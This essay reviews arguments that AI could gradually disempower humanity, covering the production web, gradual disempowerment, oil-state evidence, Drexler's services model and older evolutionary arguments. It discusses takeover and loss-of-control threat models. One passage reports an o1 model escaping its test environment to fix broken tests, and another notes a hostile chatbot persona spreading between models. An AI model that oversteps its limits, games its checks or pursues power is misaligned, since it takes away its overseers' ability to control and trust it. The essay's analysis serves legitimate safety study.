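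### The case restated in terms of accountability

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell 2023) places the production web in a wider classification of AI risks to whole societies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had earlier modeled the relationship between humanity and its machines as one between a single person and a single machine. He and Critch argue that this model is not enough, because harm can also come from "interactions between multiple systems or misuse of otherwise 'aligned' systems".

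They classify risks by whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group and whether they acted deliberately. The production web belongs to the "diffusion of responsibility" type, in which no single group is mainly accountable for creating the technology. The other five types have identifiable creators, and range from products with an unexpectedly large effect to weapons built by states.

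Critch and Russell give the 2010 "flash crash" as a real example of diffuse responsibility. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and cut the value of the American stock market by more than a trillion dollars within minutes. People reversed the damage afterwards, so the crash supports the claim that interactions can cause harm, but not that the harm would be permanent. Their comparison with the fossil fuel industry is better evidence of lasting trouble. People built that industry and still find it very hard to regulate or shut down, even though its machines have no goals of their own.

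In Critch and Russell's version of the production web, the companies now pursue a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which their software has learned by imitating human business leaders. These objectives are more recognisably human, but the software is still not intent-aligned. Software that imitates a chief executive's past decisions might keep pursuing market share after that executive has become frightened and wants to stop.

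The outcome is also less certain. Humanity has to decide when and how to physically stop the companies. In the best case, people shut them down and then suffer decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. This need not be an existential catastrophe, because people would regain control and could rebuild. In the worst case, humanity either fights a war against the companies or takes so long to organise a defence that it dies out without any fighting.

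Critch and Russell summarise the story in four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is still helping its users.
2. People gradually hand over control, because companies need to work faster and prefer to deal with other automated companies.
3. People fail to agree on when and how much to slow down or stop.
4. Once the web is self-contained, production and consumption give it no incentive to protect people, and it becomes harmful.

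This summary is the closest Critch comes to an argument from competition alone, because it mentions neither misaligned AI systems nor force. But its last step has a gap, since a company with no commercial reason to protect people might still protect them because its owners tell it to. The full story fills this gap with the companies' learned objectives.

The remedies in *TASRA* mainly involve oversight. Critch and Russell want one or more institutions to monitor how algorithms interact around the world, check whether humanity can still shut them down or redirect them, and watch for production webs as they form. Such monitoring could help whether the danger came from misaligned software or from obedient software used by competing owners.

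*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) fills the gap with a story in which the robots have no owners. They gain legal rights, join the workforce as independent persons and stand for election. Intent alignment hardly applies to them, because they have no operator to obey. But this story depends on a political decision to give robots rights, which competition alone would not force anyone to make.

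In many regions of this imagined world, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than farming it. Some people protest violently, and the machines kill them "as pests". Most of the others later die of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy. Critch and Tsimerman classify the deaths as unintentional because nobody involved aims to kill humans. That description fits the starvation much better than the killing of the protesters. The machines use force only after people have lost their economic and political power. By then, robots are the main producers and consumers and make up most of the electorate, so companies and politicians have little reason to care what people want.

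## The 2025 argument that institutions serve people because they need them

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a world run by obedient machines could still turn out badly for people. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because none of them could work without people. If AI removes that need, these institutions may stop serving people well. They published the full argument in January 2025 and a shorter version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July.

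The argument comes partly from the earlier slow accounts. David Krueger, one of the six authors, wrote *ARCHES* with Critch. *Gradual Disempowerment* also cites Christiano's 2019 post and says that one of the risks in *TASRA*, the production web, "matches ours". But neither Christiano nor Critch much emphasized the idea that institutions behave well because they depend on people.

### Six claims about dependence

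The argument has six steps:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them this way partly through deliberate action and partly without trying, because the systems rely on human work and thought.
3. If the systems rely on people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
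4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect each other, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If several go wrong together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need human work and participation. For example, a government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools even if no voter asks for them. They call this implicit alignment, and distinguish it from explicit alignment, which comes from deliberate acts such as voting, boycotts and strikes. They use "alignment" to mean only how far a system satisfies people's wants, and don't claim that existing institutions are just.

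Explicit alignment often relies on implicit alignment. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers. Elections depend less directly on people being needed, since an unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's, but soldiers and officials still have to respect the result.

The fourth claim would hold even if institutions still needed people. A company that profits from an addictive product could use AI to make it more addictive while employing thousands of workers. This is close to Part I of Christiano's account, in which society gets better at pursuing the wrong things.

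### Wages, taxes and audiences

People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas provide it to earn money, and customers can pay for it mainly because they have jobs too. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' pay in the United States has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending is around 70 per cent. Production therefore mostly follows what people want to buy, although few of them are trying to steer the economy.

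If AI does the work, companies stop paying wages, and by default most people lose the income that made their wishes count. Earlier machines didn't have this effect because they took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complicated ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. "Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that AI will take over the more complicated tasks too.

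People might not see this coming. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete. People may also stop training for a job well before a machine can do it, because they expect one eventually will. That leaves fewer skilled workers and gives companies another reason to buy the machine.

Governments need people for money, force and administration. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this need made states more responsive. Rulers who wanted an educated workforce and a motivated army had reasons to pay for schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues add that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

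Soldiers and police also limit what a government can do. They can refuse an order, and a government that badly mistreats the population it recruits them from risks a coup, or an uprising that the army does not try to stop. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law. With AI, a government could fund itself with taxes from automated companies, detect unrest before it spreads and replace its officials with software. Software that stays under the government's control would not take bribes, build a power base or object out of personal conviction.

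In "Gradual Disempowerment", "culture" covers beliefs and customs as well as art. Until now, culture has depended on people to pass it on. Recipes, crafts and ways of settling disputes often spread because they help the communities that adopt them. Harmful ideas spread too, but the damage is limited because a community with a ruinous ideology tends to lose out to others. If AI systems can create, select and pass on culture themselves, an ideology could survive with too few human believers to sustain it on their own.

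Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now behave the same way after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

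The argument about culture is weaker than the other two. A finance minister knows that the treasury needs taxpayers and can plan accordingly, but nobody is in charge of culture. The only automatic protection is that communities with very harmful ideas tend to fail, and this process has always been slow and allowed much suffering.

### How a remedy in one system can weaken another

One objection is that these systems can correct each other. If wages disappear, for example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this would solve the economic problem by creating a political one. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive and cooperative. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would no longer need anything from its citizens, so they would lose their economic influence over it. It would also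 gain economic influence over them, because they would need its payments.

Other remedies have similar drawbacks. A government that regulates AI-made news and entertainment to protect people from manipulation gains power over what voters believe. Giving voters more direct control over the government leaves it more exposed to whatever is manipulating the voters.

The redistribution example shows that people would depend more on democratic government, but not that the government would fail them. Citizens could still vote out a government that cut their payments, so the example is worrying only if democracy itself weakens when governments stop needing their citizens' money. The 2025 paper also does not measure how strongly a loss in one system affects the others. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates such effects but uses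 no observed data.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be as rich as before or richer, but their share of influence shrinks. Crime might fall and public services might improve. Elections would still take place but decide less and less. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states.

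In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs or keep their basic freedoms, even though the economy as a whole is rich. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Companies might stop making things people need because other customers pay better. A state might come to treat its population as a threat.

Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment by raising the prices of things in limited supply. Suppose people start with all of the income in an economy, and their total income then doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold. They now have 2 per cent of the income. If the prices of manufactured goods stay the same, they can afford twice as many, but they have to compete for land with buyers whose combined income is 49 times theirs. So people could end up with less land and food but more of almost everything else.

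The authors consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends. This is easier to dispute than the claim that starvation would be a catastrophe. If people were comfortable and could still change course, their loss of influence would not be an existential catastrophe.

### Evidence from states that live on oil

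Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that implicit alignment is hard to study because nobody has seen an economy or a state without it. The closest comparison they offer is the "rentier state", which gets much of its income from sources such as oil exports rather than from taxing its citizens. Oil production brings in a lot of money but employs few people. If governments treat their citizens well because they need them, governments with a lot of oil should be less accountable to their citizens.

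Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10 for democracy and checked whether fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of a group of mostly Western industrialised countries, and the government's earlier score. A state that relied on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points because of oil alone.

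Ross found a similar effect for other minerals but not for farm exports. This fits the dependence premise well, because farming employs many more people for the same value of exports, and less of the money goes straight to the government.

His tests of how oil has this effect give the argument less support. States that relied more on personal and corporate taxes became more democratic, but accounting for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 per cent. Government spending accounted for about 7 per cent and military spending for about 6 per cent. These are rough measures, but they leave most of the effect unexplained. Ross also cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but not demands for democracy.

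A more serious problem is that oil states may be undemocratic for other reasons, such as their history. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country with itself at different times, a method called "fixed effects". When Ross tried this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect on democracy, as he reported in a footnote.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this objection central in 2011. They used fixed effects with data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for oil or other resources to hold back democracy. They also examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that at most eight might have suffered politically as a result.

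*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and argued that the effect had changed over time. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts and took the profits for themselves. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production moved to democracy at almost the same rate, but after 1980 the countries without it did so more than twice as often. The later effect remained with fixed effects. Andersen and Ross also pointed out that Haber and Menaldo had looked only at resource-rich countries when they counted the eight, and so had missed how much faster other countries were becoming democratic.

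This is better evidence for the dependence premise than the original study, because the oil was there before 1980 but began to hold back democracy only after governments received the money. It also suggests that the comparison with oil states would not apply in the same way if AI companies kept their profits and paid little tax, because governments would still need money from elsewhere.

If oil money makes governments less accountable, losing it should make them more so. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests for democracy became more common and elections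 more competitive. These countries were still much less democratic than countries without oil. The peak is hard to predict, so governments are unlikely to have been changing already in anticipation, but other events around the same time could have contributed.

Ross co-wrote both follow-up studies, but other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* uses geology to separate the effects of oil from those of politics, since a government can influence how much oil a country produces but not how much lies underground. It estimates that oil production impedes democracy and the ability to raise taxes. In contrast, Brückner, Ciccone and Tesei (2011), in *Oil Price Shocks, Income, and Democracy*, found that countries with larger net oil exports became more democratic after oil prices rose.

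Political scientists still disagree about how to interpret this evidence. Ross (2015) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, thought the field was perhaps further from a consensus than it had been a decade or more earlier. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, find no agreement that oil harms democracy in general, but substantial evidence that it stabilises authoritarian rule.

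Kulveit and colleagues need more than that narrower conclusion, because they also expect existing democracies to weaken. The evidence from oil for this is much thinner. Ross's model predicts that a new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000. He notes that large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. More recently, Swenson and Schmoll found in *Ballots over Barrels* that Guyana's huge oil discovery had not fundamentally changed its politics in the way the theory predicts.

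AI might still weaken democracy in a country like Norway, even though oil did not. One explanation Ross discusses for why rich countries tend to be democratic is that their workers have education and specialised skills, which give them bargaining power against elites. Oil leaves those workers in place, but AI could take away their bargaining power. Oil states also still need human soldiers and officials. The evidence from oil may therefore understate the effect of AI, though this is untested because no government has ever been able to do without people.

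Oil states are also weak evidence about absolute disempowerment. Their rulers often keep taxes low and public spending high to avoid pressure for democracy, so citizens can lose political influence and still receive a good deal of money. Rulers who were safe from protests and coups would have less reason to be generous, but this is a prediction about AI, not a finding from the studies of oil.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

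A year before *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) proposed another route to catastrophe without a sudden takeover. According to its "accumulative" hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument allows for AI systems seizing power slowly, which neither hypothesis covers.

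The paper illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, and few people trust them. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust the news cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

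A healthier society might have survived the blackout, but the earlier harms had removed the trust, money and working institutions that people would have used to recover. Kasirzadeh therefore argues that researchers should not treat problems such as misinformation and surveillance as separate from existential risk. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses the distinction to argue that a philosophical model of how humanity might survive AI should include more ways a catastrophe could happen.

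Kulveit and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh's work as related to their own, but the two accounts have quite different premises. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires AI to replace people in most kinds of work, whereas Kasirzadeh treats job losses as one harm among several and gives criminals, terrorists and governments much of the blame. Kasirzadeh's argument also requires a shock, and institutions too weak to cope with it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, no shock is necessary and institutions may become more capable. Kasirzadeh's catastrophe begins with the electricity failing, but in the world Kulveit and colleagues describe, electricity might be more reliable than ever and mostly power computers that do nothing for people.

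They also need different explanations of permanence. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread widely, but a weaker reason to expect it to last, because the world economy recovered from the pandemic.

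### Removing misalignment and power-seeking

Even if every AI system were intent-aligned with its operator, most of Kasirzadeh's story could still happen, because obedient systems would help criminals attack power grids and help governments spy on their citizens. Some of the accidental failures might disappear, but the story does not depend on them. Removing the premise that AI systems seek power would change even less. The accumulative hypothesis is therefore largely independent of the takeover argument, but it makes a weaker case for an existential catastrophe, because there would be no powerful group of machines to stop the survivors from rebuilding after the collapse.

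The political part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument also doesn't depend on AI being misaligned. Oil wells have no goals, so if oil money makes governments less accountable, it does so without any misaligned machine. Intent alignment might even make matters worse, because a dictator whose soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd could replace them with robots that obey him.

Even if no AI system sought power, governments and companies might. Kulveit and colleagues describe states that pursue their own survival and power and see people as a threat. This resembles the takeover argument's premise that power is useful, but human governments have long behaved this way without AI.

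The economic part of the argument holds up less well in its extreme form. Obedient machines could certainly take people's jobs and leave them with a much smaller share of income. But when *Gradual Disempowerment* describes AI systems outbidding people for land, or an economy devoted to goals that are irrelevant to humans, it seems to assume that AI systems have money and purposes of their own. If every system obeyed its operator, some person would have a reason for buying the land. That could be disastrous for people who owned nothing, but the owners would still have power. The paper's answer is that society as a whole can drift away from human interests even while each system follows its instructions. But if AI is obedient, the paper gives a much better explanation of how most people could lose their influence than of how everyone could.

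## Drexler's services model and the removal of the single agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which AI can do any job at a superhuman level, but few AI systems have goals beyond their current task. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Parts of it respond directly to Bostrom's book. Drexler thinks researchers have been too quick to picture advanced AI as a single mind with a will of its own.

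The report appeared two months before Christiano's 2019 post, but Drexler had been sharing drafts since late 2016. He thanks Christiano, Critch and Krueger, among dozens of others, for ideas or criticism. So people behind three of the slow accounts probably knew his model early on, but this does not show that they borrowed from it.

### General ability without a general agent

In Drexler's model, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Translating a letter and planning a route for a self-driving car are both services. One service can call on others, as a builder calls on plumbers and electricians. Some services develop new services. If someone wants an AI that can design bridges, one system will work out what they need, and others will propose a design for the software, build it, test it and monitor it in use. Drexler calls this arrangement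 comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. Together, the services could do anything an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do, without any single system having to do it all.

This changes how AI might improve itself. In the older picture, a machine rewrites its own program until it is far cleverer than people. Drexler expects the acceleration to come from AI research as a whole:

1. Advances in AI will let people automate every human task, a bit at a time.
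2. The parts of AI research that machines can't yet do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will let people automate all of AI research.

One program might search for better network designs while another works on chips and a third prepares tests. None would need to understand the others' work or modify itself. Drexler sees no obvious limit to how fast this process could go.

Drexler also separates learning from acting. A human driver learns from their own mistakes, but a self-driving car can send its data to the manufacturer, which trains a new version on the experience of the whole fleet and tests it before release. The software in the car stays the same between updates, which makes it easier to test than a system that keeps changing while it works.

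The argument shows that AI research could speed up without a self-improving agent, but not that developers will do it this way. Drexler relies on incentives to argue that they will. Companies and armies want particular jobs done, and services can do them. He thinks a self-modifying agent would be harder to build, riskier to use, and only slightly more useful to its owners.

### Great intelligence and small goals

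Drexler's objection to the takeover argument starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, a superhuman intelligence can have the goal of translating one sentence. Knowing more chemistry, history and psychology might improve its translation, but acquiring money or protecting itself from being switched off would only waste its time. Drexler accepts that a wide range of goals would lead an agent to seek power, but points out that these goals have indefinite scope and duration, while most practical jobs have a deadline and a budget.

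He adds that developers will optimise systems to do their jobs quickly and cheaply, which should remove any planning that doesn't help with the job. Well-optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". But Christiano's influence-seeking systems would perform well too, so developers who select for performance might keep them. Efficiency would count against such a system only if its extra planning took enough time or money for someone to notice.

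Many services do not automatically combine into one agent. A client can ask one system for a plan and several others to criticize it. Drexler argues that systems would find it hard to conspire if there were many of them, with different training and conflicting jobs, and each kept no memory of earlier questions. A single system that gave accurate criticism could expose the rest. These conditions are nearly the opposite of those in Christiano's account of a correlated failure, where the most capable systems share the same flaw. But if most services run on copies of a few models, much of the diversity that Drexler relies on disappears.

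Drexler mainly attacks one of the takeover argument's five premises, the one about lasting goals. He argues that people can get the benefits of advanced AI without systems that have such goals, though he doesn't claim that such systems are impossible. He doesn't dispute the capability premise, and even expects AI to advance faster than many people think. He also accepts that power is useful to anyone with open-ended goals, including the human organisations that use AI services. He thinks misalignment is easier to avoid in a narrow task than in the overall aims of a powerful agent, but says services would reduce the problem of controlling such agents without solving it.

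Drexler's objection to the last premise, that a takeover would succeed, depends on defences being ready before a dangerous agent exists. Bostrom's takeover requires an AI far more capable than everyone else put together, and Drexler argues that no system would have this advantage in a world already full of superhuman services. People could use those services to design defences, test them against simulated attackers and put them in place in advance. This preparation is important to his case because he thinks someone will probably build an AGI agent unless others actively prevent it. But the abilities needed for attack might arrive before those needed for defence. For example, a system that finds weaknesses in software might be much easier to build than one that can defend a whole society.

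### The dangers in a world of services

Drexler devotes a section of the report to the risks of his own model. People could use AI services to build dangerous agents, or to commit crimes and attack each other more effectively. Useful services could disrupt employment, privacy and military security even if nobody meant any harm. Services might also interact in ways that produce unintended agent-like behaviour. A particularly difficult problem, in his view, is that people may deliberately build adaptable agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

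Of the dangers Drexler describes, seductive and addictive services come closest to a slow loss of control. He expects enormous scope for AI systems "to please the people they harm", and says this may raise intractable questions. Competition could make the problem worse, because companies gain customers by giving people what they think they want, as they already do with unhealthy food and sensational news. This resembles Part I of Christiano's account. But Drexler doesn't argue that people would permanently lose control, and none of his other dangers is a slow loss of control either. The catastrophic risk he names comes from misdirected AGI agents, which are part of the takeover argument.

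Drexler argues against one version of the slow accounts. He expects competition to push people to hand over "tactical" decisions to AI, such as when to fire a defensive missile or make a trade, because a person is too slow. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options and let a person choose. The chosen strategy can still include very fast responses. For example, the United States has spent decades planning a nuclear strategy that allows for an immediate counterattack. Drexler therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

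This is a reasonable objection to stories in which machines end up running every company, such as Critch's production web. It is much weaker against Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because a company can keep its chief executive and replace everyone else. Drexler expects automation that could eventually cover nearly all human tasks. If only the people at the top kept their jobs, most people would still lose the influence that comes from being needed.

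### Whether services would turn back into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that systems that only give advice will lose out to systems that act. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. Gwern replies that people want to reach their destination more than they want directions.

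Part of the argument is about speed. If a person takes up half the time needed for each trade, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the rate of trading. A company therefore gains more from removing the person as the computer improves. Drexler accepts this for tactical decisions, so it doesn't count much against him.

Gwern's chess example is more awkward for Drexler. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, people mostly picked from moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly winning because the human on the opposing team had made a mistake. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to pick from a list of excellent options in the same way. But chess players all want to win, whereas a president choosing between strategies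 is also deciding what the country should aim for. The example is therefore better evidence that people will stop choosing how to pursue their goals than that they will stop choosing the goals themselves.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can decide which data to study, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up. It can also behave like a tool whenever acting doesn't help, so with enough experience the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. This is a good reason to expect systems that act, but a weaker reason to expect them to have lasting goals, because a system can choose its own data and still stop when it has answered the question.

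Richard Ngo wrote *Comments on CAIS* (2019) after discussing the model with Drexler several times. He agrees that AI services will probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any one system can do everything. But he argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

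Ngo doubts that people can divide every complex task into separate jobs. His example is writing his reply to Drexler, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how several services would share that work. If many jobs need the same mental abilities, it may be more efficient to put those abilities into one system. Even narrow services need something to coordinate them, and a coordinator with a broad understanding of the world and plans lasting years would look a lot like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

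Competition could also bring agents back through the way companies use services. Ngo argues that a company has no reason to keep its chief executive once the executive can't improve on one AI's advice or on how another AI carries it out. The services would then merge into a single system, perhaps with a goal like maximising shareholder value. He reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. That concession is important, but the danger is still a misdirected agent that competition has helped to create, so this is a version of the takeover argument in which the agent emerges more slowly.

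A company might avoid this by keeping a human executive who only checks the AI's plans, since checking them would take little time. But the executive would have about as much control over the company as a board of directors has today. Whether that is enough depends on how well the executive can understand the plans.

### The forecast in late 2026

By late 2026, leading companies were selling AI agents that act through their users' own accounts. This supports Gwern's prediction that people would want AI to act for them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies build agents because users want them and they make business sense. But Drexler also wrote that people would want systems that plan and act in the world, and he counted agents with limited tasks as services. An agent that books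 a train ticket and stops fits his model much better than one that manages somebody's affairs for years and decides for itself what needs doing. The existence of a market for agents doesn't show how many people use them in the second way, or whether any agent has lasting goals of its own.

Drexler was less successful in predicting how developers would build such systems. He doubted that training one undifferentiated system to do radically different tasks would have a compelling advantage over combining specialised parts. But a single large language model can write software, translate and hold a conversation. Four years later, Drexler acknowledged that the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, but he thought his abstract model still fitted reality quite well.

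Limiting a system's task has also proved an imperfect safeguard. *Aren't AIs just tools?* describes how OpenAI's o1 model escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. The model didn't need a lasting goal to do this, because going beyond its limits helped with the task it had. Drexler had repeated AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's warning that even the narrow goal of playing perfect chess could lead a machine to turn everything within reach into chess computers. Drexler proposed limiting a system's time and resources as well as its goal, which works only if the system can't get round the limits.

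Drexler has since been careful not to dismiss concerns about agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a forum post, quotes his statement that the importance of these concerns is "assumed, not debated". The post also argues that if people can build a safe general AI out of tools, they can probably use the same methods to build a dangerous agent. Drexler similarly holds that services would make AGI agents easier to build.

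### Competition without an agent in charge

Drexler comes nearest to the slow accounts when he discusses the economy as a whole. He notes that several of the aims Bostrom expected of a superintelligent agent already appear in the global economy, although nobody pursues them on its behalf. Competition drives companies to improve their technology, and systems that provide something valuable attract more resources. Drexler calls these tendencies "tropisms", the word biologists use for the way a plant grows towards light. He warns against treating them as evidence of a will, or assuming that such an economy would try to turn itself into an agent.

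His model therefore lets us discuss the effects of competition in a highly automated world without first supposing that some machine seeks power. Firms could replace their workers with narrow services and still have to keep up with their rivals. But the tropisms don't show that people would end up worse off. Companies have competed for resources and better technology for centuries, and many people have become much richer as a result. An argument for catastrophe has to explain, as Drexler does not, why the same competition would stop benefiting people once machines did the work, and why people could not then change course.

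## Older roots in evolutionary theory, economics and political science

Long before Drexler's report, writers on evolution, economics and politics had explained why competition might stop benefiting people, and most of their explanations do not begin with a misaligned machine. The slow accounts therefore have two sources, this older work and the takeover argument. Christiano's comes mainly from the takeover argument, while Critch, like Kulveit and his co-authors, drew on both.

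### Butler's machines without ambition

Samuel Butler argued in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, that people were creating their own successors. He wrote that they were making their machines a little more capable every day and spending more of their lives looking after them. He thought it was only a matter of time before the machines were in charge.

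Butler did not expect the machines to want power, and wrote that "ambition will never torture them". He thought they would treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. They would stop needing people only if they could one day reproduce by themselves, which he found hard to imagine.

This is close to the claim that institutions serve people because the institutions depend on them. Horses were an unfortunate example, though, because farmers and hauliers kept far fewer of them once tractors and lorries could do the work.

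The letter is partly a joke. Butler ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. Critch does not name him as a source, and neither do Kulveit and his co-authors. The letter shows that someone could imagine a slow loss of control without the modern takeover argument, but not that Butler influenced later writers on the subject.

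### Bostrom's bangs and whimpers

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), published twelve years before his book on superintelligence, describes both kinds of catastrophe. He calls a sudden disaster that wipes out intelligent life a "bang". One example is a badly programmed superintelligence that turns the whole solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem. In a "whimper", civilisation keeps advancing but the things people value gradually disappear.

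Apart from a slow conquest by aliens, the only specific whimper that Bostrom considers likely enough to discuss is one in which evolution erodes human values. His argument has eleven steps, which come down to five:

1. Machine intelligences and "uploads", meaning human minds copied onto computers, could reproduce almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than people do.
2. The activities people value may not be the most productive ones.
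3. Anyone who spends resources on unproductive "hobbies" will therefore lose ground to those who don't.
4. A society could tax the others to support its hobbyists, but it would then lose ground to societies that didn't.
5. Hobbyists may therefore be safe only under a singleton that can set rules for everyone.

When groups reproduce quickly, small differences in their growth rates soon lead to large differences in size. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one group of uploads doubles every ten days and an equally large group of hobbyists doubles every eleven. If both have room to grow, the first group will be about ten times as large after a year.

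According to Bostrom, if property rights are nearly perfect, the hobbyists keep what they own but their share of the total shrinks. Without such rights, they may die out. Kulveit and colleagues quote his description of this "whimper" and make a very similar distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment.

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) turned the argument into two stories. In the first, uploads pay specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then to put their thoughts into words, and finally to make decisions about their personal lives. Uploads that still do these things for themselves can't compete, and eventually there may be no conscious beings left. In the second story, the workers are conscious but do nothing except work.

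Art and humour might survive if they advertised their owners' abilities, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom replies that minds that reproduce by copying themselves don't need to attract mates, and that an auditor could check their abilities with fewer resources. He also doubts that people could save what they value just by paying for it. Powerful competitors might take their property or influence governments to change the law, and people's own values might drift. If many people want a way of life to survive, each may leave the expense to the others.

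No step in this argument requires a machine to disobey its owner. The uploads who outsource their minds are doing what they want. Bostrom treats AI with badly chosen goals as a separate danger, and says that laws against building AI hostile to human values could help but would not be enough. His argument needs only a few agents that put growth above everything else, because selection would multiply them. He argues that nobody has good grounds for confidence that this won't happen, but he does not predict that it will.

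The later slow accounts start from premises similar to Bostrom's but reach a different conclusion. Bostrom does not object to machines replacing biological people, provided that the machines are conscious and their lives go well, whereas Kulveit and colleagues see the loss of human influence as the catastrophe. Bostrom wants a singleton to control evolution, and suggests that it might be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. But in the takeover argument of his later book, a singleton with the wrong goals is the disaster.

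### From emulated minds to automated companies

Some of Bostrom's ideas came from the economist Robin Hanson, whom he thanks in the 2002 paper. Bostrom cites Hanson's 1994 article on uploads and a 1998 paper in which Hanson argued that a race to colonise space would favour whoever spent everything on sending out more probes. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of uploaded minds that work too fast for ordinary people to compete. Most of these minds are short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people.

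Hanson is calmer than Bostrom about what selection does to people's values. In his 2021 blog post *On Evolved Values*, he accepts that people may decide not to compete, but says that tendencies like theirs will then become "a declining fraction of future behavior". More recently he has worried about too little selection, arguing that cultures may drift into harmful habits because the pressures that used to weed out such habits have weakened.

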